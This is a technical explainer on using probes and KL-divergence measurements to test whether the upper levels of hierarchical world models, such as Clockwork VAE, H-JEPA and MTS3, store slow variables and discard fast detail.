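# Probing slow and fast latent states in hierarchical world models

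## Hierarchical world models, probes and the question they raise

A world model is a learned system, usually a neural network, that predicts how an environment will change and, where there is an agent, how the agent's actions will change it. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to try out courses of action before taking any. A hierarchical world model makes predictions at several timescales. Its lowest level follows the environment step by step, and each level above either updates less often or predicts further ahead. Designers generally expect the upper levels to represent slower-changing, more general facts, such as which corridor a walking robot is in, and the lower levels to represent details such as the bend of its left front leg. Whether the upper levels do represent such facts is an empirical question, which researchers usually test with a probe, a small predictor trained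 to read a known quantity from the model's internal state.

### World models and latent states

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Predicting all of them many steps ahead takes a lot of computation, and most have little bearing on what an agent should do. Many world models therefore predict in a much smaller space. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) turns each such image into a vector of 192 numbers and trains a network to predict the next vector from the current one and the agent's action. Such a vector is called a latent state. Its entries have no meanings specified in advance and come to represent whatever serves the training objective.

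One image seldom shows everything that matters. It leaves out speeds, and whatever lies behind the camera. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, accordingly writes the latent state as a function of the whole history of observations $o$ and actions $a$,

$$z_t = \phi(o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t).$$

Kim also argues that preserving more information does not by itself make a state better. A planner needs the distinctions that affect its choice of action, and irrelevant details use up limited capacity. If that is right, losing information at an upper level may be good or bad, depending on which information is lost.

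### The recurrent state-space model

Much of the work on hierarchy starts from a single-level design, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced for an agent that plans from camera images. Its latent state has two parts, a deterministic part $h_t$ and a stochastic part $z_t$. At each step the model computes

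$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{(deterministic memory)}\\
z_t &\sim p(z_t \mid h_t) && \text{(prior)}\\
z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) && \text{(posterior)}\\
o_t &\sim p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{(decoder)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $f$ is a recurrent network, which combines the previous state and action by a fixed rule. The stochastic part is sampled from a distribution whose mean and spread the network outputs.

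Hafner and colleagues give a reason for using both a deterministic and a stochastic part. A model with only the deterministic part can predict just one future from a given past, and a planner easily exploits the errors in that prediction. A model with only the stochastic part has trouble carrying information across many steps, because the information must pass through a new random draw at each step. Training could in theory reduce the noise to zero in some entries, but the optimiser may not find that solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same design, with memory in the deterministic part and uncertainty in the stochastic part.

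The prior and the posterior are two distributions over the same latent state. The prior uses only the past, while the posterior also uses the latest image. The model can compute both during training, but when it imagines a future it has no images and uses only the prior. This matters when inspecting a latent state, because a posterior sample can contain information from the latest image that the model could not have predicted.

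Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over samples from the posterior:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big( -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big] \Big).$$

The first is the reconstruction loss, which is small when the decoder can reproduce the image from the latent state. For the usual Gaussian decoder, it amounts to squared pixel error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Suppose one entry of the state tracks a ball. If the prior puts the ball at pixel 10, the posterior puts it at pixel 12, and both have a standard deviation of one pixel, the divergence is $(12-10)^2/2 = 2$ nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

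The KL term trains the prior to predict the posterior and penalizes the posterior for information the prior did not predict. *Clockwork Variational Autoencoders* (Saxena, Ba and Hafner, 2021) explains that this leads the RSSM to rely mostly on the information it carries forward and to extract from each image only what it could not have predicted. The size of the KL term is therefore an upper bound on how much information the images add to the state.

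Some world models do not reconstruct their input. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), such as LeWorldModel, has an encoder and a predictor, but its training loss involves no decoder. The loss measures the squared distance between the predicted latent vector and the one the encoder later computes. An encoder that mapped every image to the same vector would make this distance zero but be useless, so LeWorldModel adds a second loss term that keeps the vectors spread out. A JEPA has no sampled prior or posterior. The nearest equivalents are the predicted vector and the encoded vector, respectively.

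### Long horizons and slower levels

To look far ahead, a model of either kind has to predict each state from the one it predicted before, so errors accumulate. A perfect one-step model would not have this problem, as Hafner and colleagues point out, but when a model has limited capacity, training it on one-step predictions does not generally produce the best predictor over many steps. They devised a multi-step training loss that helped several of their models, though their final RSSM agent did not need it, so the problem is worse for some models than others. LeWorldModel plans five predictions ahead, or 25 environment steps, and Maes and colleagues list this short horizon among its limitations.

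Search is a separate difficulty, because the number of possible action sequences grows with every step. The settings in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the scale. In its maze task, a four-legged robot takes eight motor commands at each moment. A single-level planner looking 23 predictions ahead, each spanning five moments, must therefore choose 920 numbers (23 × 5 × 8). The top level of the three-level model plans five steps, with four numbers describing each action, so it chooses 20. The levels below still have to fill in the movements, but only over short stretches.

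A frame-by-frame model may also lose information that it needs much later. Saxena and colleagues generated long videos of two handwritten digits moving around a frame. The single-level RSSM lost the digits' identity by around frame 300, while their hierarchical model, Clockwork VAE, kept it for all 1,000 frames. That comparison is based on sampled videos. Across four datasets, Clockwork VAE ranked slightly better than the RSSM among five models, with an average rank of 2.25 against 2.75.

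A slower upper level should help with all of this. It covers the same time in fewer steps, so it has fewer chances to lose information, and training should favor keeping whatever stays predictable over a long interval. Zhang and colleagues also argue that when the goal is a place, a latent state that records every joint angle is a poor measure of distance to the goal, because a robot in the right place but the wrong pose can still look far away. The hierarchy can also be in the policy instead of the world model. Director, the agent in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022), has an ordinary RSSM and a policy in which a manager picks a new goal every eight steps. These are reasons to build slower levels, but they do not establish what a trained level contains.

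### Probes and their scores

Saxena and colleagues suggested, as future work, scoring a model's predictions by how well a probe, a separately trained network, could extract known attributes of the scene from the model's representations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general method with language models in mind. Researchers freeze a trained model, collect the internal representation it produces for each input, and train a second, usually small, model to map that representation to a property of interest.

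In LeWorldModel's TwoRoom environment, for example, a dot moves between two rooms through a door. The simulator records the dot's coordinates, but the world model receives only pixels. To probe for position, researchers run many frames through the frozen encoder, pair each latent vector with the true coordinates, fit a probe on some of the pairs and test it on others. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), which follows the LeWorldModel protocol, uses 50,000 latent vectors from each environment for fitting and 5,000 for testing.

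A linear probe predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of the latent entries plus a constant, $\hat{y} = Wz + b$. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network, which can also combine the entries in non-linear ways. On LeWorldModel's latent vectors, the linear probe's predictions correlated with the true position at 0.996. On those of DINO-WM, a world model built over pretrained image features, the linear probe reached 0.824 and an MLP probe reached 0.999. Position was recoverable from both models, but a weighted sum was not enough to recover it accurately from DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues describe information that an MLP probe recovers much better than a linear one as present but potentially entangled. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* proposes a change of training objective that, in the same environment, made the linear probe worse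 and the MLP probe better.

Squared error depends on the units of the variable, so comparisons between variables need a common scale. The normalised mean squared error (NMSE) divides the probe's error by the variable's own variance, and R-squared is its complement:

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \mathrm{NMSE}.$$

If the dot's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the probe is typically off by 2 pixels, the NMSE is $4/100 = 0.04$ and R-squared is 0.96. A probe that always predicted the average position would have an NMSE of 1 and an R-squared of 0. A probe can do worse than this on new data. For a property with several dimensions, such as position in a plane, Zhang and colleagues average the NMSE over the dimensions with equal weight.

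Correlation is a less strict measure than squared error, because shifting or stretching a prediction doesn't change its correlation with the truth. On Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, linear probes for the agent's location had nearly the same correlation with the truth for DINO-WM (0.977) and LeWorldModel (0.974), but their squared errors were 1.888 and 0.052.

Each of these scores depends on the probe and its data as well as the model. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) makes this point in general terms, and the DINO-WM figures illustrate it, since the latent vectors were the same and only the probe changed. Belinkov adds that a probe can recover information the original model never uses. A related result comes from TwoRoom, where an earlier model, PLDM, matched LeWorldModel's linear probe score for position but planned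 better.

### Slow, holding slow variables, abstract

Calling an upper level slow and abstract can imply up to three claims. The weakest is that its vector changes little from one moment to the next. A stronger claim is that the level holds slow variables, meaning properties of the environment that take many steps to change. The strongest is that the level is abstract because it has discarded fast detail that the level below keeps.

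Each needs its own measurement. The distance between successive vectors can show that a state changes slowly, without a probe. Showing that the state holds a slow variable requires a probe for that variable. Showing that it has discarded detail requires probes for fast variables at both levels, because a poor score at the upper level alone might mean that the model never encoded the variable anywhere. A level shows selective abstraction if it loses the fast variables while the slow ones remain recoverable.

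A latent state can change slowly even if it holds almost no information about the input. In Clockwork VAE, an upper level computes a new state only at fixed intervals and copies the old one in between. With four levels, each four times slower than the one below, the top state changes once every 64 frames, and it would do so even if it consisted of random numbers. Saxena and colleagues trained such a model on the drifting digits. The KL term, summed over a training sequence, was 397 at the bottom level and 0.0001 at the top, so almost no information from the video had entered the top state.

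A level that holds slow variables has not necessarily discarded the fast ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a model on two simulated manipulation tasks, Push-T and a cube-lifting task. They found that its second level kept the slow variables and lost little other information, although it predicted twice as far ahead as the first.

Discarding detail may also not be enough to make a state abstract, because abstraction usually implies keeping the right information. Within one recording, nothing changes more slowly than the background. Judging from the images it generates, Clockwork VAE's top level appears to store wall and floor textures in maze videos, while lower levels store the camera's position. Textures may help an agent that navigates by landmarks, but they are no use to one that has to pick up a cube. Zhang and colleagues report a clearer failure on DROID, a collection of real robot videos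 in which the scene changes from one recording to the next. A single-level model trained on prediction, without an added term tying its states to the robot's actions, kept the scene's identity but discarded information about the robot, and plans made with it scored zero.

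## Identifying what each level stores and when it updates

Before fitting a probe to a level, a researcher needs to know when its state changes, which inputs affect it and whether any information about the environment reaches it. Most of this can be found in the model's equations and training logs, without labelled data. Clockwork VAE is a convenient first case because its levels update on fixed schedules and Saxena and colleagues measured how much information enters each level. It is a video model, and each level works much like an RSSM without actions.

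### When each level ticks

Clockwork VAE uses one stride, $k$, between every pair of neighbouring levels. Level $l$ computes a new state $s^l_t$ only at its active steps,

$$\mathcal{T}_l = \{\, t \in [1,T] \;:\; t \bmod k^{\,l-1} = 1 \,\},$$

and at every other frame it copies the latest one:

$$s^l_t = s^l_{\tau}, \qquad \tau = \max\{\tau' \in \mathcal{T}_l : \tau' \le t\}.$$

With $k = 6$, level 2 ticks at frames 1, 7, 13 and so on, and level 3 at frames 1, 37, 73 and so on. (Read literally, the formula gives level 1 no ticks, because any whole number leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 1. Level 1 is meant to tick at every frame, and the condition $(t-1) \bmod k^{\,l-1} = 0$ gives the right answer for all levels.)

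Upper levels update only a few times in each training sequence. Saxena and colleagues trained on sequences of 100 frames, which at a stride of 6 contain 16 complete level-2 intervals and two complete level-3 intervals. With three levels and a stride of 8, the top level updates only once per sequence, so it is never trained to predict its own next state. They suspect that more top-level transitions would improve the model.

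### What each state can read

The model defines a joint distribution over the frames $o$ and the states at all $L$ levels:

$$p(o_{1:T}, s^{1:L}_{1:T}) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(o_t \mid s^1_t)\Big)\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\;\prod_{t \in \mathcal{T}_l} p(s^l_t \mid s^l_{t-1},\, s^{l+1}_t)\Big).$$

The first product is the decoder and the second is the transitions. Each new state depends on the previous state at the same level and the current state of the level above, if there is one. With $k = 6$, six successive level-1 states share one level-2 state as context.

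At a tick, the computation runs from the highest active level downwards. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network, combines the level's previous state with the state above to produce the deterministic part $h$. The posterior over the stochastic part $z$ also uses an embedding of the images,

$$e^l_t = e(o_t, \dots, o_{t+k^{l-1}-1}),$$

which covers every frame up to the level's next tick. A convolutional network embeds each frame, a further network processes the embeddings, and the model adds them up.

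This window extends forwards in time, so at $k = 6$ the level-3 posterior at frame 1 has already drawn on frames 1 to 36. If a probe recovers a digit's position at frame 20 from that state, the information may have come directly from frame 20, so the result is not evidence of prediction.

Adding the embeddings may also discard the order of the frames. If one network processes every embedding in the same way, the sum is the same whatever order the frames came in, so the direction of motion would be hard to recover from a single window. A poor probe score for direction at an upper level would then reflect how the encoder combines frames, not what the level learned to leave out.

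The decoder reads only level 1, and no connection from encoder to decoder bypasses the latent states. Anything visible in a frame, such as wall texture, must therefore be in the level-1 state when the model generates that frame, even if it came from level 3. A probe should find many slow variables at both levels, and finding texture at level 1 does not show that the model keeps it there from one frame to the next. Fast variables are likely to distinguish the levels better.

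### Why slow information is cheaper to hold higher up

The training loss has a reconstruction term for every frame and a KL term for every tick at every level:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p(o_t \mid s^1_t) \;+\; \sum_{l=1}^{L}\;\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_l} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q^l_t \,\|\, p^l_t\,\big]\Big].$$

As in the RSSM, information carried forward from the previous state incurs no KL penalty, and here the same is true of information from the level above. Upper levels update less often and so have fewer KL terms, which Saxena and colleagues argue makes it easier to store slowly changing information there.

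Suppose identifying a wall texture takes 5 nats and the texture stays in view for 36 frames. If level 1 extracted it afresh from each frame, it would need $36 \times 5 = 180$ nats. Level 1 could instead extract it once, for 5 nats, but the information could then be lost at any of the next 35 transitions. Level 3 also needs 5 nats, and the copying rule preserves its state exactly for all 36 frames.

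A level 1 with perfect memory would incur the same 5 nats as level 3. The advantage of using the upper level therefore depends on how quickly the lower one loses information, and training might do little to move slow information upwards in a model with a very good recurrent network.

The loss also does nothing specific to keep fast detail out of upper levels. A digit moving at constant velocity has a different position in every frame, but its starting position and velocity determine those positions until it next hits an edge. An upper level could store both about as easily as level 1 could. Limited capacity may discourage this, since each level's state has only 20 stochastic and 200 deterministic entries in most of the experiments. Still, the objective gives a reason to expect slow variables at upper levels but not much reason to expect fast ones to be absent, so the claim that upper levels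 leave out fast detail needs separate evidence.

### Measuring how much information enters each level

A level can have a clock and a place in the equations and still go unused. Havtorn, Borgholt and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech*, describe the general problem, known as posterior collapse, in which a model learns to ignore part or all of its stochastic state. The KL term offers a quick check. For a single state with a fixed prior, the average KL over the data splits into two parts:

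$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z \mid o)\,\|\,p(z)\big] = I(o; z) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big].$$

Here $I(o;z)$ is the mutual information, or how much information the state carries about the images, and $q(z)$ is the posterior averaged over all images. The last term is never negative, so the KL is an upper bound on the mutual information, though it can be a loose one. For example, if the prior has mean 0, the posterior has mean 3 for every image, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the KL is $3^2/2 = 4.5$ nats but the mutual information is zero. Training the prior should shrink such gaps, but may not remove them.

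Saxena and colleagues trained versions of Clockwork VAE with one to four levels on Moving MNIST, the videos of two drifting handwritten digits. They summed the KL over the time steps of a sequence, with these results in nats:

| Model | Stride | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | none | 440.50 | | | |
| 2 levels | 6 | 389.40 | 39.18 | | |
| 3 levels | 6 | 366.70 | 45.28 | 6.29 | |
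| 4 levels | 4 | 397.10 | 41.20 | 2.66 | 0.0001 |

The level-1 figure falls as the number of levels increases from one to three and the upper levels store some of the information instead. The four-level model has a higher level-1 figure than the two- and three-level models, but it is not directly comparable because memory limits required the smaller stride.

The top level of the four-level model is practically unused. This may be partly because its interval is 64 frames long, so a 100-frame training sequence contains only one complete interval. The lower levels may also have already captured whatever was worth storing. The KL values do not distinguish between these explanations.

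An unused level is a useful negative control for later probing. A probe on it should do no better than guessing the mean, so a better score on held-out videos would suggest a mistake in the procedure. However, the recurrent state can change from tick to tick without any input, so a probe may still predict elapsed time and any variable that tends to rise or fall over an episode.

Saxena and colleagues infer from the falling totals that higher levels tend to store less, and that the videos contain more short-term than long-term structure. But the totals also fall because upper levels tick less often. If we count complete intervals in a 100-frame sequence, the three-level model takes in about 3.7 nats per tick at level 1, 2.8 at level 2 and 3.1 at level 3, so its top level is well used by this measure. In the four-level model, the values per tick fall from 4.0 at level 1 to 1.6 at level 2, 0.4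 at level 3 and almost zero at level 4. It seems best to report both the total and the value per tick.

An upper bound can also rule out some contents. Identifying two digits, each with ten possibilities, takes $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, or about 4.0 if their order does not matter. Level 3 of the three-level model received up to 6.29 nats, so it could have held both identities. Levels 3 and 4 of the four-level model received at most 2.66 nats between them, and nothing flows up to them from the levels below, so they cannot have held both identities reliably. If that model kept the identities, at least some of that information must have been at level 2 or lower.

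Beyond this, the KL does not show what information a level stores. The 6.29 nats could be information about the digits' identities, their starting positions or the slant of the handwriting. To find out what the top level stored in maze videos, Saxena and colleagues had to hide the context frames from it and inspect the images the model then generated.

The KL also measures what enters a level at each tick, not what the level contains. A state can carry a fact for many ticks after it adds to the KL once, and level 1 can receive facts from above without adding to its own KL. A state may therefore hold a lot of information even when the KL at one tick is low. We can conclude that a level is empty only if its KL is near zero at every tick and it receives nothing from above.

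### Changing the speed of the data

Saxena and colleagues also trained Clockwork VAE on faster and slower versions of Moving MNIST. With faster digits, the KL rose at the lowest level and fell at the levels above. With slower digits, more information entered the middle and top levels. The top level's KL followed the same trend but stayed small, which they suggest is because the only global information in these videos is the two digit identities.

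This is better evidence than a single set of KL values, because the clocks stayed the same while the data changed. The division of information between levels evidently depends on how fast things move, and the architecture does not fix it in advance. The experiment needs no labels, so it is easy to repeat on other datasets with an adjustable frame rate.

It does not identify which variables moved between levels. Position may have become slow enough to be worth storing higher up. Alternatively, the upper level may get a clearer input when the digits move slowly, because the frames in its window look more alike and adding their embeddings blurs less. Probes for position, velocity and identity at each speed could distinguish these possibilities.

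Comparison with a model whose levels all tick at every frame would help show whether the clock matters. Saxena and colleagues built such a model with the same levels, and its average rank of 2.62 across their four datasets fell between those of Clockwork VAE and the single-level RSSM. However, they published KL values by level only for the models with slower clocks, so some of the difference in what the levels store may come from stacking them, and would appear even if every level ticked at the same rate.

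### Other designs with a slow state

Clockwork VAE examines in unusual detail what each level stores. Several later models also have a slow state that updates on a preset timescale, but the inputs to that state differ between models, which affects what a probe could find.

The Multi Time Scale State Space model (MTS3), which Shaj, Gholam Zadeh and colleagues, in *Multi Time Scale World Models*, applied to robots and an excavator arm, has a slow state $l_k$ called the task descriptor. It is constant for a window of $H$ steps and affects the fast state $z$ as follows:

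$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + B a_{t-1} + C\,l_k + \text{noise}.$$

The slow state is therefore a constant input to the fast dynamics. After each window, the model updates its estimate of $l_k$ with all $H$ observations. During the window, however, the fast level uses the prior estimate, which reflects the window's actions but only the observations from earlier windows. A probing study should report which estimate it used.

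On the excavator data, recorded at 100 steps per second, $H = 30$ gave better long-range predictions than $H = 75$ and much better ones than values of 10 or below. With $H$ at 30 or 75, the predictions jump visibly at the window boundaries. The slow state clearly influences the output, but these tests measure only prediction error. The datasets include good targets for a probe, such as a robot arm's payload or the slope of the ground under a wheeled robot.

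*Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) stacks one RSSM on another. It divides the lower model's states into chunks, usually of eight steps, and gives the upper model the last state of each chunk along with a compressed version of the chunk's actions. The upper model learns to reconstruct that lower-level state in full, so its training objective favors keeping fast detail.

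Schiewer and colleagues mainly checked what the upper model stored by passing its states back through the lower model's decoder and comparing the result with the true observations. In a simple navigation task, the decoded positions followed the agent's path reasonably well, though errors grew as the model predicted further without new data. The agent's position can change at every step, so this upper level appears to have kept a fast variable. They take the result as evidence of a correct abstraction, but it is evidence only of accuracy, because a model that discarded nothing could do equally well.

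In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, by Fujii and Murata (2025), the robot controller's slow and fast states both update at every step, with time constants of 32 and 4. In networks of this kind, an update usually moves a slow unit's activation 1/32 of the way towards its newly computed value, and a fast unit's 1/4 of the way. The slow state receives the previous fast state as input, but never the image. New information can enter only through four categorical variables with four options each, which allows at most 8 bits per step.

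Fujii and Murata expected the slow state to represent the overall progress of the task, such as the locations of the balls and the pot lid. Part of the training loss discourages a clean separation between the slow and fast states, because it trains the model to reconstruct the current image from the slow state alone. The robot succeeded in 70.7% of trials, compared with 51.2% using a single-level model. This supports the design as a whole, but the single-level model also used a different recurrent unit, and success rates don't measure what the slow state contained.

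Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Beyond Single-Speed Reasoning*, give their agent, SF-RSSM, a slow branch that updates every $k$ steps. It reads the last $k$ actions but only the current image, where Clockwork VAE would read the whole window. They expect the longer interval to filter out short-term noise. The training loss also includes

$$\lVert h^{\text{fast}}_t - h^{\text{slow}}_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(z^{\text{fast}}_t \,\|\, z^{\text{slow}}_t\big),$$

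which pulls the two states together so that the fast branch can learn from the slow one. Probes might then find much the same variables in both, even if the slow branch is doing its job.

| Model | Slow state | When it updates | What it reads | Evidence about its content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTS3 (Shaj and colleagues) | Task descriptor | Every $H$ steps | All observations and actions in the window | Assumed; the main experiments measure prediction error |
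| Two-level RSSM (Schiewer and colleagues) | Upper RSSM state | Usually every 8 steps | Last lower-level state and compressed actions | Partly tested, by decoding states into observations |
| Active inference robot (Fujii and Murata) | State with a long time constant | Every step, by a small amount | Previous fast state | Expected; supported by decoded images and success rates |
| SF-RSSM (Wang and colleagues) | Slow branch of an RSSM | Every $k$ steps | Current image and last $k$ actions | Assumed from the design; the headline results are for policy performance |

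None of the evidence in the last column separates slow variables from fast ones. The KL check works only for models with a prior and a posterior. MTS3 has both, and the drop in its slow state's variance after each window would serve the same purpose. H-JEPA has no such distributions, so its evidence has to come from probes.

### Probes on a speech version of Clockwork VAE

Havtorn and colleagues probed the levels of a Clockwork VAE that they had adapted to raw speech. In the model they probed, level 1 updates every 64 audio samples (4 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second) and level 2 every 512 (32 milliseconds). They considered a hierarchy reasonable for speech because individual sounds last between 10 and 400 milliseconds, word-level features last longer, and the speaker stays the same throughout a recording.

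Their first test was recognizing phonemes, the basic units of speech sound. They trained a recurrent network to transcribe phonemes from each model's latent states and compared it with one trained on a Mel spectrogram, a standard hand-designed description of sound. With all 3.7 hours of labelled speech, the error rate was 36.4% for Clockwork VAE and 24.1% for the spectrogram. Clockwork VAE had the highest error rate of the seven inputs tested, and this was also true with one hour and with ten minutes of labelled speech. They tested every level of the hierarchical models but published only the best result for each, which for Clockwork VAE came from level 1. Level 1 would be expected to do better because phonemes change fairly quickly, but without the level-2 score we can't tell how much better it did.

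How well Clockwork VAE's states appear to represent phonemes depends heavily on how they are tested. In a second test, Havtorn and colleagues took the recordings of a single speaker, averaged the latent states over the known duration of each phoneme, reduced them to five dimensions and classified each phoneme by its nearest neighbours. This time, both levels of Clockwork VAE clearly beat the spectrogram. Noise may explain part of the difference, because the transcription network was trained on random samples of the latent state, while the second test averaged 100 samples at every time step before averaging over the phoneme. The second test also supplied the phoneme boundaries and involved only one voice.

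The most relevant test used two variables that stay constant throughout a recording, the speaker's gender and height. If slower levels hold slower variables, level 2 should do well on both. The learned states generally did better than the spectrogram, but level 2 did worse than it on gender. Havtorn and colleagues suggest that level 2 may have learned to ignore gender more than level 1 did.

This is weak evidence against a simple rule that slow variables move to the slow level. Level 2 is slow only compared with level 1. An average test recording lasts about three seconds, or about 96 level-2 ticks, so level 2 would still have to preserve information about the speaker through many transitions. The test also averaged each level's states over time before classifying them. This removes fast variation from level 1 and leaves a slow summary of the recording, which may have erased much of the difference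 between the levels that the test was supposed to measure.

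## Choosing variables to probe for and measuring how fast they change

The speech results suggest that calling a variable slow means little until researchers measure how quickly it changes in the data and compare that with how often each level updates. It is best to do this before fitting any probes, because otherwise it is easy to call a variable slow just because the upper level retains it.

### Which variables to include

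A test for selective abstraction needs at least one slow variable and one fast variable, both recoverable from level 1, and a threshold for counting a variable as recoverable. *MotionJEPA* (2026), which probes models trained on synthetic games, counts a feature as encoded if the NMSE is at most 0.1, a threshold based on the scores of a network with random weights.

Probing such a pair can give evidence for or against selective abstraction. If the error for the fast variable rises between levels 1 and 2 while the error for the slow one stays the same, level 2 is selectively abstract. If both errors rise, level 2 has lost information more generally, perhaps because it is too small or poorly trained. If neither rises, level 2 has kept the information about both variables.

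Zhang and colleagues chose these targets for H-JEPA in simulation:

| Environment | Slow targets | Fast targets | Unlabelled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourRoomDistractors | Agent's position | Distractor's position | |
| Visual AntMaze | Robot's position in the maze | Body state (27 numbers) | |
| Push-T | | | Agent's position and velocity; block's position and orientation |
| OGBench Cube | | | Cube's position and orientation; position, yaw and opening of the gripper; joint positions and velocities of the arm |

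The manipulation targets have no labels because they all change at similar rates.

In FourRoomDistractors, the agent is a dot that moves between four rooms, and the distractor is a second dot. Both move at 2.5 pixels per step, but the distractor also teleports to a random place every 35 steps on average. Its position therefore changes faster than the agent's and is harder to predict. It also does not depend on the agent's actions. If level 2 does not retain the distractor's position, any of these three differences could be the reason.

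AntMaze's fast target is the robot's body state, a set of 27 numbers that includes its joint angles and velocities. The model receives these numbers as input alongside each image, so a probe can very likely recover them at level 1. Some of them may change fairly slowly. For example, the direction the torso points may change mainly at corners. An average score over all 27 could hide that level 2 had kept a few of them, so it would be useful to report separate scores for orientation, joint angles and velocities.

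The list should preferably include a slow variable that is irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the walls. The agent's position is both slow and useful, so if an upper level keeps it, we can't tell which property was the reason. H-JEPA trains without a reward and has no information about usefulness, so we expect it to treat useful and irrelevant slow variables alike. A model trained partly on reward might keep only the useful ones. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) offers a simple design in which a dot moves over background noise that either stays fixed or changes at every step. The fixed noise is slow and irrelevant, and the JEPA models failed when it was present.

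The camera and background are fixed in all four of H-JEPA's simulated environments, so a researcher would have to add an irrelevant slow variable. Door state in FourRoomDistractors is another useful slow variable, but it is not among the probed targets. Each door is randomly open or closed for a whole episode, which changes the route between rooms.

When two variables are correlated, a probe may predict one using only information about the other. *MotionJEPA* gives an example from Pong, where a probe could estimate the bat's position from the ball's location and wrongly suggest that the model encodes the bat. Random starting states and actions reduce such correlations. With recorded data, a researcher can try to predict the fast variable from the true value of the slow one. If that gives an NMSE of 0.6, a probe score of 0.6 at level 2 is no evidence that level 2 encodes the fast variable.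 This check seems particularly necessary on Push-T, where the agent has to stay close to the block to push it.

### Slow feature analysis

The idea that slow features are worth extracting is older than world models. Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, credits an early description to Hinton in 1989 and lists a series of models from 1991 onwards. The argument starts from vision, where a small eye movement can abruptly change the light reaching one retinal receptor, while the objects in view usually change over several seconds. A slowly changing feature computed from the receptors' signals is therefore likely to reflect the objects.

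Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned this principle into an algorithm, slow feature analysis (SFA). It searches for functions of the input whose outputs $y$ change as slowly as possible, as measured by

$$\Delta(y) = \langle \dot{y}^2 \rangle,$$

the squared rate of change averaged over time. Each output must have zero mean and unit variance, which rules out a constant, and must be uncorrelated with the slower outputs already found. Wiskott also gives a more intuitive form of the same measure, $\eta = \frac{D}{2\pi}\sqrt{\Delta(y)}$, where $D$ is the length of the recording. For a sine wave that completes five cycles in that time, $\eta = 5$.

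In Wiskott and Sejnowski's experiments, the same network could learn to ignore an object's position, size, rotation or contrast, depending only on the training stimulus. Which features are slow therefore depends on the data. For instance, AntMaze's training set combines episodes in which the robot heads for a goal four cells away with others in which it picks a new random direction every 10 steps. The robot's position may well change at different rates in the two kinds of episode, so speeds should be measured on the same mixture of data that the model trained on.

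### Autocorrelation time and the spectral centroid

Autocorrelation measures how similar a variable is to itself some frames later. For a variable with zero mean and unit variance, the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the average of $y_t\,y_{t+k}$. It equals 1 at lag 0 and usually falls as the lag grows. The autocorrelation time is commonly defined as the first lag at which the autocorrelation drops below $1/e$, or about 0.37.

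The spectral centroid is the average frequency of a signal, usually weighted by the power $P(f)$ at each frequency $f$:

$$c = \frac{\sum_f f\,P(f)}{\sum_f P(f)}.$$

Its inverse, $1/c$, is a typical period in frames. SFA's $\Delta$ contains similar information but weights each component by the square of its frequency, so it is more sensitive to fast components.

These measures can disagree about the same variable. Suppose a variable has a 40-frame cycle plus a tremor with a four-frame period that makes up 10% of its variance. The tremor changes the autocorrelation time only from 8 to 9 frames, but it cuts the inverse centroid from 40 frames to 21 and the typical period implied by $\Delta$ to 12. A little sensor noise can therefore make a slow variable look fast, so it helps to look at the whole spectrum before relying on one number.

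A variable that is constant within each episode, such as the doors in FourRoomDistractors, needs separate treatment. Subtracting its mean over the episode leaves only zeros, so it has no centroid.

### The frequency gap

Zhang and colleagues summarise how far apart the speeds in a dataset are with the frequency gap. They take the true trajectory of each entity, such as the robot's position or its body state, at the level-1 sampling rate, which in the simulated environments is one frame for every five environment steps. They normalise the amplitudes, so that a variable measured in large units does not dominate, and compute one spectral centroid per entity, pooled over episodes. The gap is the largest centroid divided by the smallest:

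$$\text{gap} = \frac{\max_i c_i}{\min_i c_i}.$$

They illustrate it with one AntMaze episode of 81 level-1 frames. After normalising every dimension to zero mean and unit variance, they find an inverse centroid of about 35 frames for position and about 4 for body state, a ratio of 8.3 before rounding. As a check that does not involve frequencies, they also sum the absolute changes from frame to frame, and the total for body state is roughly ten times that for position. Their plot omits the 14 velocity dimensions for readability, but the ratio is 8.3 with or without them.

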